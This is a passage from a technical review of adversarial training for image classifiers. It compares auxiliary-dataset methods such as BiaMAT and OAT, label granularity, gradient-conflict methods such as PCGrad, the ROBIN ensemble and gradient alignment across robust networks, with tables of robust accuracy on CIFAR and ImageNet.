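Two of the results above suggest that an auxiliary task might add little when the baseline is already more robust. Rotation prediction added 5.6 points to plain adversarial training but only 1.2 to TRADES, and under AutoAttack the vehicle-or-animal task helped the ResNet-50 but not the more robust WideResNet. Lee and Lee's method, BiaMAT, differs by giving the auxiliary task its own labelled images. A developer would now need to know whether an auxiliary task helps a network trained on millions of generated images, but none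 of the four studies of rotation, pretraining, street scenes and GAT tested this.

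## Experiments that change the labels or the gradients

Adding an auxiliary dataset gives the network more images to train on, more labels to learn, and an extra gradient that updates its encoder. Any of these could change robust accuracy. To separate their effects, some experiments change only the labels, and others control or measure the gradients.

### True labels and uniform targets

Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) removed the auxiliary labels with out-of-distribution augmented training (OAT). This method adds images that belong to none of the main classes and adversarially trains the main classifier to give every class the same probability on them. As Lee and Lee explain, OAT assumes that different image collections share non-robust features, so a classifier can learn to ignore those features by training on almost any images. But training toward equal probabilities can only weaken a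 feature's influence, so OAT can't teach the encoder new robust features.

BiaMAT (biased multi-domain adversarial training) uses uniform targets for some auxiliary images and true labels for the rest. To compare the two, Lee and Lee first trained networks with only one kind of label for the auxiliary images. The main task was CIFAR-10, and the auxiliary images came from SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100, Places365 (photographs of scenes) or a shrunken version of ImageNet. They trained wide residual networks against L-infinity attacks of size 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which was 48.53% without auxiliary images.

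| Auxiliary dataset | True labels only | Uniform targets only | Full BiaMAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 47.44% | 48.53% | 48.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.48% | 49.89% | 50.08% |
| Places365 | 48.88% | 49.24% | 49.48% |
| ImageNet | 50.33% | 49.81% | 50.78% |

True labels did better than uniform targets only for ImageNet. Lee and Lee expected this because ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, such as dogs, ships and trucks. Learning to tell dog breeds apart can teach the encoder robust features that help it recognise dogs. Learning to read house numbers mostly teaches it the shapes of digits, which is a case of negative transfer. Uniform targets avoid negative transfer but lose the benefit of ImageNet's labels.

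However, these differences are small. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about half a point, which is about the size of the 0.52-point advantage of true labels for ImageNet. The advantage of uniform targets was clearer for SVHN (1.09 points) and CIFAR-100 (1.41 points). But for SVHN, uniform targets gave exactly the baseline accuracy, so there is no sign that suppressing non-robust features on house numbers helped.

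The comparison also changes both the labels and the head that the images train. Images with true labels train the auxiliary head, while images with uniform targets train the main head. Caruana's shuffle would be a better control because it would keep the auxiliary head in use.

Lee and Lee found a much larger difference between OAT and BiaMAT when they used only the 100,000 ImageNet images most similar to CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 51.54% with OAT's uniform targets and 57.01% with BiaMAT. The baseline appears to be the TRADES network, which scored 53.93% without auxiliary images, so uniform targets reduced robustness by about 2.4 points. This fits the earlier calculation that a uniform target weakens both robust and non-robust features when the auxiliary images contain both.

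A dog photograph from ImageNet can also help as another example of a dog, so this result doesn't show that ImageNet's own labels matter. Lee and Lee tested this possibility with a method from Carmon and colleagues, which ignores the auxiliary labels and uses CIFAR-10 labels guessed by an existing classifier. With 100,000 ImageNet images, this method reached 56.56%, only 0.45 points below BiaMAT. Most of the benefit on these images therefore seems to come from having more examples of the main classes.

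### Choosing a label for each image

An auxiliary dataset can contain both helpful and unhelpful images, so BiaMAT chooses between true labels and uniform targets image by image:

1. Adversarially train on the main task alone for five epochs.
2. Find the average confidence on a batch of main images, where confidence is the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. Multiply this average by a constant, such as 0.55, to get a threshold.
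3. For each auxiliary image, compute the main classifier's confidence. If it is below the threshold, train the main head on the image with a uniform target. Otherwise, train the auxiliary head on it with its true label.
4. Add the weighted auxiliary losses to the main loss and update the network.

If the average confidence is 0.6, for example, the threshold is 0.33. The threshold then stays fixed while the classifier's confidence in each image changes. Training on uniform targets lowers that confidence, so an image that starts just below the threshold may stay there even if it shows one of the main classes.

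The selection mostly works as intended. Lee and Lee report that about a third of ImageNet images exceeded the threshold. The share was 85% for the ImageNet classes that match "airplane", 50% for those that match "cat", and 29% for classes with no match in CIFAR-10. But 75% of grey whale images also exceeded it, probably because whales and ships both appear against the sea. High confidence shows that an image resembles a main class, but not whether the resemblance is in the object, the background or a non-robust feature.

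Choosing image by image added little robustness. For each dataset, full BiaMAT scored between 0.08 and 0.45 points above the better of the two simple approaches. With ImageNet, Lee and Lee tried six threshold constants, got robust accuracies from 49.85% to 50.78%, and used the best in their main results. The six results averaged 50.39%, almost the same as the 50.33% from using true labels for every image. BiaMAT's main practical advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know in advance which kind of label suits a dataset.

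BiaMAT outperformed adversarial training that used no auxiliary images, especially when the main task was harder. With ImageNet as the auxiliary dataset, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.53% to 50.78% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.13% to 27.65% on CIFAR-100. When Lee and Lee used TRADES instead, it rose by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 points on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy also rose in all four cases.

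With Places365 as the auxiliary dataset, BiaMAT raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.1 points under 100-step PGD, but by only 0.95 points under AutoAttack and 0.77 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly compares the scores of the correct class and a wrong class instead of using the cross-entropy loss. PGD evidently missed many adversarial examples for the BiaMAT network. Uniform targets might contribute by changing the size of the main head's scores.

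To test whether BiaMAT learns better robust features, Lee and Lee repeated the image-rebuilding experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, using features from a BiaMAT network and a baseline network. Under FGSM, new networks trained on the BiaMAT images had an accuracy of 31.82%, and those trained on the baseline images had 30.79%. Accuracy varied by about a percentage point between runs. The difference favors BiaMAT, but it is too small, and FGSM is too weak an attack, to show that BiaMAT's features are more robust.

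Adding a second auxiliary dataset didn't help. Places365 and ImageNet together gave 49.58%, compared with 50.78% for ImageNet alone. Lee and Lee suggest that, in small batches, less useful images replace more useful ones. They found some support for this by training CIFAR-10 classifiers without attacks. Adding noisy images to a set of clean extra images raised the error slightly with batches of 128 or 256 but lowered it with batches of 384 or more.

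The order of training can also affect robustness. When Lee and Lee adversarially pretrained a network on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 42.36%, compared with 55.48% when they trained on both datasets together using TRADES and BiaMAT. Both approaches used the same auxiliary images, but fine-tuning often started at a reduced learning rate, which may have left the network too little time to adapt to the main task.

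In a small test with a smaller network, robust accuracy was 51.48% with BiaMAT, 52.74% with generated images and 53.21% with both. For a developer who already has generated images, adding BiaMAT therefore raised robust accuracy by less than half a point, which is within sampling error.

### Finer labels under adversarial training

Li, Pan and colleagues showed that replacing coarse labels with finer ones can make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, found the opposite under adversarial training. For each experiment, they picked one CIFAR-10 class and trained nine networks on the same images. One network learned to distinguish the chosen class from the other nine. The rest were trained with progressively finer labels, up to all ten classes.

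Every network was tested on the same two-class question, whether or not an image belonged to a chosen class. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer to that question. If the chosen class was "dog", making the network label a cat as an airplane didn't count. This prevents the ten-class network from looking worse simply because an attacker has more wrong answers to aim for.

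Averaged over 20 random orderings of the classes, robust accuracy fell as the labels became finer. Most of the fall came between two and six classes, and accuracy changed little from six to ten. When Qian and colleagues trained networks without attacks, clean accuracy on the two-class question rose slightly with finer labels. This doesn't contradict Li, Pan and colleagues, who measured the *robust* accuracy of networks trained without attacks.

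The fall could result from the mechanism that Wei and colleagues proposed, in which adversarial training suppresses robust features that the finer classes share. It could also result from differences in the targets of the training attacks. A two-class network trains only on attacks across the boundary that the test measures, while a ten-class network also trains on attacks that make it classify cats as airplanes, so it gets less training at that boundary. A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping the fine labels but making every training attack cross the coarse boundary.

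### Filtering and projecting parameter gradients

A developer can control which auxiliary updates reach the encoder instead of changing the labels. Du and colleagues (2018) proposed using an auxiliary task only while it agrees with the main task. *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes this rule as leaving out an auxiliary task if the cosine between its parameter gradient and the main task's is negative.

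PCGrad, a method from Yu and colleagues (2020), removes only the conflicting part of a gradient. If g_main·g_aux is negative, it replaces the auxiliary gradient with:

g_aux − (g_aux·g_main / ‖g_main‖²) × g_main

The corrected auxiliary gradient is perpendicular to g_main. PCGrad also corrects g_main in the same way, using the original auxiliary gradient, and then adds the two corrected gradients. With more tasks, it has to compare every pair of gradients, which takes a lot of computation.

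Suppose g_main = (1, 0) and g_aux = (−1, 2), which have a cosine of about −0.45. As before, the dot product of the combined gradient with g_main shows how quickly the main loss falls:

| Method | Combined gradient | Dot product with g_main |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the gradients | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Cosine rule | (1, 0) | 1 |
| PCGrad | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 |

Adding the two tasks' gradients stops progress on the main task. The cosine rule restores all of that progress by leaving out the auxiliary task. PCGrad restores most of it and also makes progress on the auxiliary task. PCGrad treats the two tasks equally, so it isn't specifically designed to protect the main one.

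The images, labels and heads stay the same under all three methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of conflicting updates. But the result depends on whether the main gradient comes from clean or attacked images. In the earlier two-feature example, a cosine rule based on the clean loss would keep an auxiliary task that strengthens the non-robust feature and reject one that weakens it. Using the adversarial loss would reverse both decisions. PCGrad also depends on this choice, because it corrects only conflicts with the gradient it is given.

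The cosine rule may also remove the auxiliary bias late in training. In ordinary joint training, the two gradients are fully opposed by the end. The cosine rule would drop the auxiliary task before that point and continue training on the main loss alone. The bias would then disappear if the main loss has a single best solution, but it could survive if many solutions fit equally well.

Both methods compare gradients of the ordinary training losses. Li, Feng and colleagues discuss them as ways to improve performance on unattacked images and use "robust" to mean tolerant of noisy auxiliary labels, so their work provides no evidence that either method helps against adversarial examples. Guided Adversarial Training includes gradients from attacked images in its Pareto weighting, but this weighting is meant to balance all its losses and doesn't test the cosine rule.

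Li, Feng and colleagues also argue that protecting the main task too strongly can hurt performance. In their Cityscapes example, a related method, OL-AUX, gave depth estimation a tenth of segmentation's weight, and both tasks did worse than when depth was trained more. They report that gradient norms can range from 0.1 to over 100 between tasks, so an auxiliary gradient can dominate the update even when its cosine with the main gradient is positive. Their method scales each auxiliary gradient to the norm of the main one and then gives it a weight below 1.

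### Input gradients of separate classifiers

Qian and colleagues used their result on coarse labels to build a ten-class classifier called ROBIN (robust binary aggregation). They adversarially trained ten separate networks, each to distinguish one class from the other nine. ROBIN chooses the class whose network gives the highest score. To make ROBIN fail, an attacker has to lower the correct network's score, raise a wrong network's score, or both.

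If the input gradients of the correct network and a wrong network point in the same direction, one perturbation can fool both efficiently. For each image, Qian and colleagues calculated the cosine between the correct network's input gradient and that of each of the other nine networks, and kept the largest value. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this maximum averaged about 0.2, or an angle of about 78°. The gradients of five ordinary ten-class networks were much more closely aligned.

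The attack results support the idea that the same perturbation rarely fools several of ROBIN's networks. Attacking the networks one at a time and keeping any successful result fooled ROBIN on 3,263 of the 10,000 test images. Attacking all ten together fooled it on 3,641, only about 12% more.

ROBIN was usually more robust than one ten-class network with the same architecture. These are the results under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10:

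| Architecture and budget | One ten-class network | ROBIN |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, L2 0.5 | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-18, L2 0.5 | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-18, L-infinity 8/255 | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 43.9% | 44.7% |

Low alignment may not be the reason for these gains. ROBIN uses ten networks instead of one, and each network has an easier, two-class task. Qian and colleagues note that a single ResNet-50 is only slightly more robust than a ResNet-18, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gains. But averaging several networks can help even when enlarging one doesn't. They compared ROBIN's gradients with those of five ten-class networks, but compared its robust accuracy with that of only one. Comparing it with the robust accuracy of an ensemble of ten such networks would be more informative.

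ROBIN's networks don't share an encoder, and all of them stay in use after training. The design is therefore useful for studying how separate input gradients affect a joint attack, as in the theorem of Mao and colleagues. But it doesn't show what happens when an auxiliary task changes a shared encoder and the developer then discards the auxiliary head.

### Robust networks with similar input gradients

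Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that robust networks trained on the same task have similar input gradients, in contrast to the low alignment between different tasks. They studied four ordinary and four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, using the same four architecture types in each group.

For each image, they turned the classifier's input gradient into a sensitivity map, which gives each colour value a 0 if its gradient is very small and otherwise +1 or −1 depending on the sign. They used the cosine between two maps to measure how far two classifiers agree about which values matter and in which direction. Having many zeros doesn't by itself raise the cosine, because random signs in the remaining places would cancel on average.

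The ordinary classifiers had noisy maps, with little overlap in which parts of the image mattered. The adversarially trained classifiers had maps concentrated on meaningful parts of the image, and these parts matched across architectures. This fits the earlier account of robust features. If adversarial training removes many fragile patterns, different networks have fewer patterns left to rely on and may end up using the same ones.

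Wang and colleagues also measured how often adversarial examples made for one classifier fooled another. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, examples made for one robust classifier fooled a different robust classifier 5.8% of the time on average. Examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other ordinary classifiers 2.8% of the time. Both rates are low, but the robust classifiers are also much harder to fool directly than the ordinary ones. Direct attacks on the robust ResNet-50 succeeded 32.2% of the time, and examples made for the other robust classifiers fooled it about 7% of the time, roughly a fifth as often.

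Adversarial examples don't always transfer between networks with the same architecture. Examples made for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time, even though direct attacks on the ordinary network always succeeded. Comparing networks with the same architecture isolates the effect of adversarial training better than comparing different architectures, but this experiment included no auxiliary task.

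The results for ROBIN and for robust ImageNet classifiers are compatible. ROBIN's networks perform different tasks, so they can rely on different robust features and have nearly perpendicular gradients, whereas networks that perform the same task may need the same features and have similar gradients. Gradient alignment between two classifiers can therefore be a side effect of learning robust features, and doesn't necessarily mean that either is vulnerable to attack.

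### Using alignment to predict robustness

Ghamizi and colleagues found a correlation between gradient cosine and robust accuracy, but they calculated it from networks whose robustness they had already measured, so it doesn't show that alignment can predict which new auxiliary task will help. Qian and colleagues likewise measured the alignment and robustness of the same classifiers. Chen and colleagues raised robust accuracy by making input gradients less aligned, but they used one set of three tasks and didn't predict the effect of a new one.

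Lee and Lee came closest to a successful prediction, using the similarity of datasets rather than gradients. They used earlier studies to classify ImageNet as closely related to CIFAR-10 and the other three datasets as weakly related. They then correctly predicted whether true labels or uniform targets would work better for each of the four datasets, although only the differences for SVHN and CIFAR-100 were clearly larger than sampling error.

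A researcher could test gradient alignment in the same way by fitting its relation to robust accuracy on some auxiliary tasks and using that fit to rank others. All the networks would need the same main task, to avoid the problem of pooling different main tasks in Ghamizi and colleagues' shortcuts. For parameter gradients, the researcher should also compare cosines from clean and attacked images, since the two can lead to opposite choices.
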